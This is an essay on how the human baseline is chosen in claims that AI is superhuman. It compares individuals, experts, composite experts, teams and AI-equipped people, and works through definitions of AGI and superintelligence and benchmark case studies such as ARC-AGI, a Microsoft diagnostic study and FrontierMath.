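# Choosing the human baseline for superhuman AI: individuals, experts, teams and people equipped with AI

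## What a claim of superhuman performance compares

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system superhuman at a task when it performs the task better than humans do. Whether a system qualifies depends on which humans it is compared with. In 2017, developers tested CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, against four radiologists. It did better than three of them and worse than the fourth, so it was superhuman compared with most of the group but not with its best member.

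A claim of superhuman performance compares an AI system's performance with human performance, called the human baseline. Setting a baseline means choosing which people to use, how they work together, which tools they may have, and how much time and money they get. Published claims often specify only one or two of these choices, so readers have to guess the rest.

### Four choices in every baseline

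The people in the comparison may be members of the public, practitioners or world champions. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so almost any working pneumonia detector beats the public. The most demanding choice is the composite expert, an imaginary person who is as good at each task as the best specialist in that task. An AI that ranked second in the world at each of a thousand tasks would lose to the composite expert on every one, though no living person would come close to its overall record.

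Those people may also work alone or together. Designing an airliner takes a company of engineers, so an AI that outperformed each of them individually might still fall well short of the company. But groups also lose time when members wait for one another, and they sometimes settle on a worse answer than their best member had at the start.

The hardest part of choosing a human baseline is deciding which tools people may use. A chess champion loses to a chess engine, but a champion who may consult the engine is a different opponent. An unaided individual is one person working without AI or any other tools the test forbids. AI-equipped people are individuals, teams or institutions that may use AI for the task, and the comparison then depends heavily on which AI they use. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, while designing a testing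 plan at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their rule is that human participants should get the same tools as the AI. But if the AI may search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures searching instead of memory. Modern AI systems can also call on other AI systems, so the rule, taken literally, would sometimes give AI to the human participants too.

The remaining factors to compare are time and money. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles on which the average online worker scores about 64%. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle, whereas a person will solve one for about $5. The same $3,000 would pay for 600 human attempts, which is a rather different baseline from one online worker.

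### Whom the definitions name

The two main terms in debates about advanced AI also compare AI with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that. Definitions of these terms have used quite different people as the baseline.

In his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition of such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The phrase "any man" sets the machine against individuals, not teams such as a laboratory or a law firm. Because it must beat every individual, including the cleverest chemist at chemistry and the cleverest lawyer at law, the baseline is in effect a composite expert. Good did not say what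 tools the person may use or how long they may take.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the term, changed how he defined it. In 1997 he wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In the book it is any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...", with no mention of the best humans. The later definition therefore depends heavily on how much "greatly" requires, since an AI could greatly exceed the ordinary person in a field and only match its specialists.

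The wording has since become politically important. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The call itself does not define superintelligence. The introductory paragraph above it, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed all humans at only three in five cognitive tasks would fall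 under the ban by the second description but not by the first.

The phrase "all humans" is also ambiguous in both versions. It can mean each human individually, in which case the AI must beat the best individual at every task, or all humans together, in which case the AI must beat whatever they could achieve by cooperating. A regulator would have to choose between these meanings, though I suspect most signatories never had to.

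#### Percentiles and educated adults

Some researchers have tried to replace "humans" with a population that one could test. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by percentile. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The top grade, "Superhuman", goes to a system that "outperforms 100% of humans". "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so the comparison group changes with the task. For English writing, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The top grade is strict enough that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets only "Exceptional".

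Morris and colleagues explicitly left open whether the human baseline should include tools. They thought the answer might vary by task, and gave the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be of little use to a regulator, because the realistic alternative is a person in a car with driver assistance.

Burnell and colleagues chose a broader population, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They score a system on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, by the share of this sample it beats. This comparison is sensible for ordinary human ability but weak at the extremes, because a representative sample of a thousand adults will probably not include one world-class mathematician. Burnell and colleagues therefore call for further scrutiny even of a system that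 reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar bar, requiring an AI to equal or surpass a "well-educated adult" in the breadth and depth of its mental skills.

#### Workers and top experts

Other definitions start from jobs. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Unlike most definitions, this one includes cost. "Unaided" means that the machines must work without human help, but nothing in the question stops the workers from using machines. If workers could use the same AI they are being compared with, they could copy its answers and match its quality, so it could be cheaper than them but never "better". Respondents presumably pictured workers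 with some ordinary set of tools, but the question did not specify which.

It is hard to know how much the picture matters, but the answers did vary with the question. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this milestone by 2047. Other respondents answered a question about every occupation, with the same phrase about unaided machines doing the work better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Grace and colleagues remarked that a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close, and they could not explain the 69-year gap. The questions also differed in other ways, and the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

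The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a higher baseline than workers in general. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group defined Top-Expert-Dominating AI as AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This is roughly the composite expert again, and the AI only has to match it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses almost the same term. Its author later explained that the comparison sets aside "narrow experience that's very specific to this job". This loosens the standard, because an AI could count as dominating the experts even if an engineer with twenty years on one drone design still beat it at that design.

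The group's other milestone, the Automated Coder, is defined by an employer's choice rather than by test scores. It is reached when an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for that work. (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies the leading AI company.) This compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, so an AI can reach the milestone while engineers equipped with AI still far outperform it. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both, 60 with AI alone and 40 with engineers alone. It would keep the AI if forced to choose, so the milestone has been reached, but laying off the engineers would still reduce its output by 40%.

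#### Many experts at once

The last set of definitions compares AI with groups of people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets even full AGI at the combined level of large collections of top experts, says that "No human has this type of intelligence", and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that level.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes comparing an AI with an ensemble of experts on the same tasks, with the same infrastructure and price caps. For each family of tasks, the AI's score is its average quality minus the experts', with the difference divided by its standard error. The AI wins the family if its score reaches a threshold, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, it must win every family and show signs of sustained self-improvement.

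The fair conditions are welcome, but a margin of two standard errors only shows that the AI is likely to be ahead, even if its lead is small. The standard error is the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With a spread of 10 points, the AI needs a lead of 2 points on 100 tasks but only 0.2 points on 10,000 tasks.

The fullest specification again comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median individual, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one that beats large collectives of experts at virtually everything. Its example of such a collective is "tens of thousands of well-coordinated expert-level humans" who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, which amounts to at least 100,000 person-years of work. The ASI must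 reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

The definition limits people to the tools of 2010 because better technology makes people more capable, which makes the human threshold, in the paper's phrase, "a moving target". Without a limit on tools, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without this limit, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually identically with and without help from a large group of people. They judged this a higher bar, possibly much higher, and kept the 2010 limit.

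The table sets out what each definition fixes.

| Definition | Which people | How they work | Tools | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Anyone, "however clever" | Alone | Open | Open |
| Bostrom (2014) | "Humans" | Open | Open | Open |
| Future of Life Institute | "All humans" | Open | Open | Open |
| Morris and colleagues, top grade | Every human | Alone | Open | Open |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | Alone | Same as the AI's | Speed measured separately |
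| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Alone | Open | Open |
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Open | Open | AI must be cheaper |
| *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, top-expert milestone | Top experts | Open | Open | Open |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Experts | In ensembles | Same infrastructure | Same price caps |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Experts | Tens of thousands, coordinated | Those of 2010 | Ten years; money open |

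### Two camps

The blanks under "Tools" matter because they leave open what tools the humans have, and the main disagreement about advanced AI involves that question. One camp, which includes Good, Bostrom and the AI Futures Project, expects AI to far surpass all humans, or takes that possibility very seriously. Software can be copied and sped up in ways that brains cannot, and these writers see no reason for progress to stop near the human level. The other camp takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to remain a tool under human control and its effects to arrive over decades, at the pace people and institutions adapt.

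Both camps accept that AI can beat unaided individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it does so at chess and that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they deny that there is any useful sense in which "AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI", and their confidence that people can stay in control depends heavily on this. The first camp's worst fear is that an AI, or an AI's owner, will gain a lead large enough to prevail over everybody else. Since everybody else will have AI too, this could happen only if an AI can outdo people who have AI's help. An AI could meet Genewein and colleagues' definition in full by beating tens of thousands of experts equipped as in 2010. That would bear out the first camp's forecast without contradicting the second camp's claim, because those experts would have had no useful AI to help them.

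## Individuals as the baseline: ordinary people, experts and the best at each task

Most tests that compare AI with people use individuals working alone. Researchers choose among four kinds of individual: the average person, the typical professional, the best living person and the composite expert.

The average person, meaning someone picked at random from the public, is a suitable baseline for tasks that need no training, such as visual puzzles. This baseline is too easy to beat at skilled work, such as reading X-rays, and researchers more often use the typical professional, someone of average ability among those who do the task for a living. The four radiologists compared with CheXNet were a very small sample of such professionals.

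One possible baseline is the best living person at the task. Ratings identify that person in chess, but few professions rank their members. Researchers therefore usually use the best score in their sample, and the best of twenty volunteers is unlikely to be the best in the world. The baseline can also drop while the AI stays the same. If only one radiologist outperforms an AI, for example, the AI will become the best in the world when she dies, even if it hasn't improved.

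On a single task, the composite expert is the same as the best living person. The two differ once a test covers several tasks, as in this invented example with three people and three tasks, each scored out of 100.

| | Chemistry | Law | Translation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Chloe | 40 | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Average of the three | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
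| Composite expert | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The AI's overall score of 80 beats Ben's 70, the highest among the three people. It also beats the group's average on each task. But on each task, one of the three people scores 90, so the AI loses to the composite expert on all three. A firm that could hire only one of the four would do best with the AI, but a firm that already employed Ana, Ben and Chloe and gave each of them the task they do best would get worse results by switching to it.

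The composite expert also gets stronger as the group grows, since another person can raise the best score on a task but cannot lower it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes two people who scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles. Together they solved every puzzle, so their composite scored 100%. The effect is much larger with ordinary test-takers. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten online workers tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them, although the average worker solved about 64% of the evaluation set.

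### Two human scores for one test

ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to those puzzles, came out in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test, listed two scores for a human panel, 100% and 60%. The 60% is the average test-taker's score. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task within two attempts, the same number an AI gets.

Each task in *ARC-AGI-2* shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. About a third of tasks have two or more new grids. To find out which tasks people could solve, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people with a pool of 1,848 new grids. They kept a task only if at least two people solved at least one of its grids. The panel was therefore bound to score 100%, because the tasks it failed had been removed. That score belongs to the panel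 as a whole rather than to any participant, each of whom attempted only about 33 grids on average.

A panel can score far higher than its individual members. Suppose nine people try every task, and each has an even chance of solving it, independently of the others. Each person will score about 50%. Suppose also that the panel passes a task when at least two people solve it. The chance that none of the nine solves a given task is 1 in 512, and the chance that exactly one does is 9 in 512, so the panel will score about 98%. Once the organisers drop the tasks it failed, its score rises to 100%. This rule also keeps some very hard tasks. A task that only a ninth of people can solve has about a 26% chance of being kept.

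In *ARCANA* (2026), a more recent set of 200 puzzle tasks, the average person scored 68.96%. At least two people solved 192 of the tasks, so the human score under the two-person rule was 96%. *ARCANA* kept the other eight tasks, partly because whether a task passes can depend on who happens to take part. For example, one of the tasks draws on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew.

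Even the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which tasks are included and how the results are averaged. Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 62% of the grids they attempted, including many left out of the final test. They also give 66% for pooled attempts and 75% for results averaged task by task. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that all three figures are too high for the 120 tasks on which the public leaderboard scores AI models. It suggests that the 75% mostly reflects the large, easier training set. On the 120 scored tasks, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task succeeded, which makes the average person's score 53% or lower.

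AI has now passed the average person by any of these measures. In March 2025 the best public systems scored below 10%. According to the forum post, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, and Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%. ARC Prize had paid its human panel about $17 a task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams in the annual contest scored above 85% on a separate private set. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. The private set should be about as hard for people as the leaderboard set, because Chollet and colleagues sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets.

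The winner still fell short of the panel's 100%. No AI could beat that figure, and an AI that equalled it would have done alone what the panel needed hundreds of people to do. Someone who reads "humans: 100%" on a leaderboard and pictures an ordinary person will conclude that AI is still behind, when it is nearly 40 points ahead of that person.

ARC Prize ran into a related problem with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Players are scored on how few actions they need. At first the human baseline was the second-best player on each level, which is close to a composite expert. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a test-taker could beat this baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. The foundation switched to the median player on each level and loosened the cap on level scores, which together raised scores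 by only half a percentage point. A score of 100% now means that an AI completes every level at least as efficiently as the median player. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that carries its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% on the standard set-up. Human players remember their own reasoning without special software, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison.

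### Doctors without their usual aids

How well professionals perform depends heavily on what they may consult. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals each finding only when asked. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

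The 21 doctors practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, completing about 36 each, and got 19.9% right on average. The best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got about 80% right across all 304 cases. Its visits and tests cost $2,396 a case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. A more expensive configuration reached 85.5%. The difference in cases does not explain the AI's lead, because it did at least as well on the newest 56 as on the rest. Memorisation does not explain it either, since most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

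The doctors in the study could not work as they normally do. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, chatbots or any other outside source. All 21 were also generalists, mostly in primary care, while the cases came from across medicine. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist. The study therefore compared the AI with the typical generalist, and gives little evidence of how it would fare against the composite expert, meaning the right specialist for each case.

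Nori and colleagues defend the ban on the grounds that a search could turn up the answer, since the cases are online, and that some search engines now display AI-written summaries. These are good reasons to ban search engines and chatbots, but much weaker reasons to ban consulting a printed textbook or a colleague. The AI in effect had access to textbooks, because language models are trained on vast amounts of medical writing.

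MAI-DxO also uses a panel, in which one language model plays five doctors who debate the case, including one whose job is to challenge the leading diagnosis. The configuration that scored 85.5% runs several panels and picks the best diagnosis. The AI's lead over the doctors doesn't depend on these panels, because o3 scored 78.6% without one. Even GPT-4o, a considerably weaker model, scored 49.3% and beat the best doctor.

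The study describes its figures for doctors as a "first-order approximation" and acknowledges that real doctors may consult guidelines, colleagues and AI. It adds that the result is especially relevant to doctors in remote or poorly resourced places. That is partly fair, but even a remote clinic usually has a textbook and a telephone. The doctors' average would have to quadruple to match the AI's, and a textbook seems unlikely to raise it that much. Consulting a specialist or a chatbot might raise it much more, and for chatbots the relevant evidence comes from trials in which doctors use AI.

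### How pay, time and recruitment move the score

A human score also depends on how researchers find their participants and what they reward. ARC Prize paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. It meant the bonus to encourage effort, but according to the forum post, the bonus also encouraged people to skip hard puzzles. Someone could spend 15 minutes on a hard puzzle and earn $5, or use that time to solve six easier ones, at the median of 2.2 minutes each, and earn $30. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping one after ten seconds counted as a failure. The same people would probably have scored higher on a fixed set of puzzles with no time limit.

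The doctors in the Microsoft study had no time limit on each case but were told to complete as many as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, which is not long for cases that a leading medical journal chose for their difficulty. The study did not test whether more time would have helped.

Recruitment can matter even more. On the first ARC-AGI, the two private testers, who were not a random sample, scored over 30 points higher than the average online worker, even though the workers had three attempts at each puzzle and were given the public set, which most people find easier than the private one. The difference therefore probably comes from who the people were and how hard they tried. But on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's scores and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. Within a broad sample, those traits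 may matter less than motivation, although this sample included only people who had agreed to spend an hour and a half on puzzles for money and then turned up. About 30% of those who registered did not.

Small samples make it especially hard to compare an AI with the best person, because the top scorer is partly just lucky. If all 21 doctors had been equally good, each with a 20% chance of getting each case right, the highest score over 36 cases apiece would still have been about 33% by chance. The actual highest score was 41%, which suggests real differences in skill but probably overstates how well that doctor would do on new cases.

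### What reports should disclose

Readers can allow for these effects only if a report describes them. In tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, a safety decision may depend on the human baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for such tests, with 28 criteria that they refined with comments from 23 outside experts. For a human baseline, the report must describe:

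- who the participants were and how the developer recruited them;
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- the conditions under which they worked.

A developer that uses no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. The report on the AI model must include all of this. The report fails the criterion if it leaves out a careful human baseline that a test's creators published in their own paper.

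McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a laboratory test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A developer treats any AI score below 60% as strong evidence that the AI lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. Suppose the undergraduates were bored and badly paid, and would have scored 75% if they had tried. An AI that scored 65% would then trigger further testing even though it was worse than a motivated undergraduate. If the developer instead recruited unusually good undergraduates, a dangerous AI could pass as harmless. STREAM would not prevent either mistake, because it grades only the reporting. A poor baseline can still earn full marks if the developer describes it fully, but readers could at least see what was wrong with it.

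The 2025 review and checklist on human baselines by Wei and colleagues are not specific to weapons. McCaslin and colleagues cite the review to point out that developers may describe an AI as "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans are. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading AI models from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three reports included several of the details STREAM recommends, but they gave many others inconsistently, and all omitted a few.

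### Is the individual the right comparison?

The main advantage of testing people alone is that it isolates one person's ability. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", and a doctor who scores 80% with a chatbot open may be copying the chatbot. Such tests are also easier to repeat, because another laboratory can recruit similar people and give them the same puzzles and the same 90 minutes. A score for people who use AI goes out of date when the AI does, but unaided people change slowly, so researchers can use one human score to judge several generations of AI as long as the questions stay secret.

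But hardly anyone does serious work alone and without tools. A hospital considering MAI-DxO needs to know whether it would improve on the care patients get now, from doctors who can look things up, ask for a second opinion and refer difficult cases. The 19.9% figure is for doctors working without that help, so beating it can show that the AI has a skill most generalists lack, but not that patients would be better off.

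One compromise is to allow ordinary tools and forbid only AI. This keeps AI's contribution out of the human score while bringing the test closer to real work. Genewein and colleagues do roughly this when they limit their experts to the technology of 2010. The restriction is getting harder to arrange, since an ordinary web search may now return an answer written by AI. Researchers could still supply textbooks, guidelines and an offline library, though this would make the test less realistic.

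The missing tools matter less when the gap between the AI and the person is large. No book of openings would help a chess champion beat a modern engine, so comparing the engine with an unaided champion is good enough. In medicine, the most valuable aid may be another doctor. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether medical AI systems should be compared with the individual physician or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists".

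## Teams, crowds and institutions as the baseline

Teams, crowds and institutions outdo their individual members in different ways. In a team, such as a hospital team, people work on a problem together, divide it up and correct one another's mistakes. In a crowd, people answer separately, and someone combines the answers by averaging them, counting votes or picking the best. An institution, such as a firm, a market or a science, outlasts its members, so it can train newcomers and spend decades on one question. A claim that AI outperforms "a group of experts" could refer to any of these.

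Psychologists have compared teams with individuals for about a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey, lists seven studies, and groups did better than individuals in most of them. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning puzzles much more often than people working alone, and members often rejected one another's wrong suggestions. But in a 1952 experiment by Taylor and Faust, groups of four did no better than pairs at a version of twenty questions.

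A team may outperform an individual partly because more people try each problem, as with the panels that tried the ARC-AGI puzzles. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle alone, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it. A team of four that solved 59% of such puzzles would therefore have gained nothing from discussing them.

Averaging can produce an accurate answer even when nobody in the group has one. If a hundred people guess an object's weight and each is typically wrong by 10 kg, the average will typically be wrong by only 1 kg, provided that their errors are independent. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, so if the object is a hollow box that looks solid, the average will be too high. Forecasters often average their predictions, and teams of bots can do the same.

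### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, its set of 300 very hard mathematics problems. About forty people took part, including exceptional undergraduates and experts with graduate training in a relevant field. Epoch divided them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Epoch compared their results with those of OpenAI's o4-mini on its medium setting, then the best-performing model on FrontierMath.

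| | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

The AI beat the average team by less than one problem, which is close to a tie on a test this short. The teams scored between 13% and 26%, and the best team solved six problems, one more than the AI.

The 35% is a combined score that counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, so humans had up to eight attempts at each problem while the AI had one. AI researchers call these conditions "pass@8" and "pass@1". The extra attempts could have raised the human score a great deal. If every team had a 19% chance on every problem, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would fail on a given problem would be 0.81⁸, or about 19%. The combined score would then have been about 81%, or nearly 19 problems.

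The actual combined score was only 8 problems, so the teams must have solved largely the same ones. The teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, which is an average of four or five teams for each solved problem. No team solved any of the other 15. Giving the humans more attempts therefore helped much less than it would have if their successes had been spread randomly across the problems.

Some of the gain from combining teams came from expertise rather than luck. Sixteen of the problems were in advanced topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had experts in all four fields. Pooling the teams filled those gaps, but a single team with broader expertise could have filled them in one attempt. Epoch concluded that a fair human score on these problems was between the two figures, at around 20–30%.

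Epoch also estimated how people would score on all of FrontierMath. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set, so Epoch reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same method predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini on the full set, but its actual score was 19%. Epoch suspected that the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, the true figures would be nearer 15% and 27%, although this correction is also crude.

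The problems also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. At that rate, about ten of the competition's 23 problems would have had errors, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of the 15 that nobody solved. Those errors could have lowered the AI's score too, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between humans and AI.

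A single AI now scores far above even the 52% that Epoch estimated for all eight teams combined. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of Tiers 1–3, the levels from which Epoch drew the competition problems. On Tier 4, a later and harder set, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that model, which means it missed one of the 41 private problems. It reports 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

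### The symmetry rule

The competition suggests that, for a fair comparison, if the humans get several attempts, teammates or tools, the AI should too. This extends the rule about tools that Burnell and colleagues adopted at Google DeepMind. Under the extended rule, the average team's 19% should be compared with the AI's 22%, and the teams' combined 35% with a combined score for eight attempts by AI.

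It is hard to say how much those attempts would have helped. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini in Epoch's preliminary tests, so pooling the two AIs would have left the score at 22%. But many more attempts can make a large difference. By later in 2025, AI models had together solved 57% of the full set, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Comparing that combined score with the average human team's score would repeat the original mistake, this time in the AI's favour.

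A combined score also assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. Epoch had an answer key, but a client who received eight different answers from eight teams would not, and might choose a wrong one. The combined score is therefore the most that pooling could achieve, and the client gets that much only if they can check answers reliably. This is sometimes possible in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a hospital has no such program for checking eight conflicting diagnoses.

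AI systems can also work in teams. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times to break up problems and check the work, solved nine. If the people in the baseline may divide up a problem and criticise each other's drafts, ProofCouncil is the natural AI entrant, since it does much the same with copies of one model. Every problem was solved by at least one of the five systems, so their combined score was 100%.

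### Equal numbers, equal time or equal money

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888, about 52 times Astra's $36. Even $1,888 would pay a group of mathematicians for only a short time. The symmetry rule requires equal resources, so the result of a comparison depends on how one measures them.

Comparing five people with five copies of an AI means little until someone specifies how much computing each copy may do. Equal numbers seem natural for people, since each person has one brain and a limited working day, but an AI has no such unit. For each problem, Epoch's standard test allows a model up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). A developer could use those on one long attempt or ten short ones.

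Equal time has a different fault, which is that a deadline limits people much more than it limits software that can run in parallel. In the competition, o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, so a single copy working through all 23 in turn would have needed two to eight hours, roughly comparable to the teams' 4.5 hours. But 23 copies working side by side would have finished within 20 minutes, and a developer could have used the remaining four hours for a dozen more rounds.

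More time might also have raised the human score. Participants who answered Epoch's survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem. Epoch cites research on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance eventually levelled off while people kept improving. A week-long competition might therefore have favoured the teams of 2025, although this is weak evidence about today's models.

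Money is the most useful common measure for comparing a team of experts with multiple copies of an AI, because adding an expert or a copy costs money. Epoch paid participants outside the top three teams $150 each, so a team of five cost $750. At First Proof's price of $3.60 a problem, GPT-6 Astra could now attempt all 23 problems about nine times for $750. The $150 payment was well below what experts charge for their time, so the cost of a team at realistic rates would cover many more AI attempts.

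Giving people and AI equal budgets also has drawbacks. The price of AI falls quickly. First Proof reports that in its previous round, ProofCouncil cost $3,200 and OpenAI's model cost $117, and each solved two fewer problems. A human baseline set at equal cost therefore becomes harder to match every few months, even if the people and their wages stay the same. Money also cannot buy more experts at short notice, because training a number theorist takes years.

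Budgets should also include the cost of failed attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, of which it had fully solved 63%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. If failures cost as much as successes, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to between $1,100 and $11,000. Even the higher figure is only about a month of a US professor's pay.

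The mathematician Terence Tao made a related complaint in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and they built a test to avoid this selective reporting. They chose 68 open problems in advance from those posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AIs $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other AIs solved none. If a group of mathematicians were given the same problems and budget, their results could be compared with the AIs' results.

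Giving each side the same amount of money and a stated deadline is probably the fairest default when the question is who would do the job better. Giving each side the same number of attempts suits the narrower question of how often a person or an AI can solve a problem at all. Reporting results at several budgets would help in either case, because an AI that loses at $10 a problem may win at $1,000.

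### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Institutions are much harder to test in a 4.5-hour session. But they often come up in arguments about superintelligence, because some people think companies and governments are already superhuman minds.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three ways of exceeding human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. A collective superintelligence, as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it, consists of many smaller intellects whose combined "performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

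No existing company can meet this definition, because "any current cognitive system" includes today's companies, governments and sciences, and none of them can vastly outstrip itself. The word "current" also ties the human baseline to a particular date, much as Genewein and colleagues did when they limited their experts to the technology of 2010.

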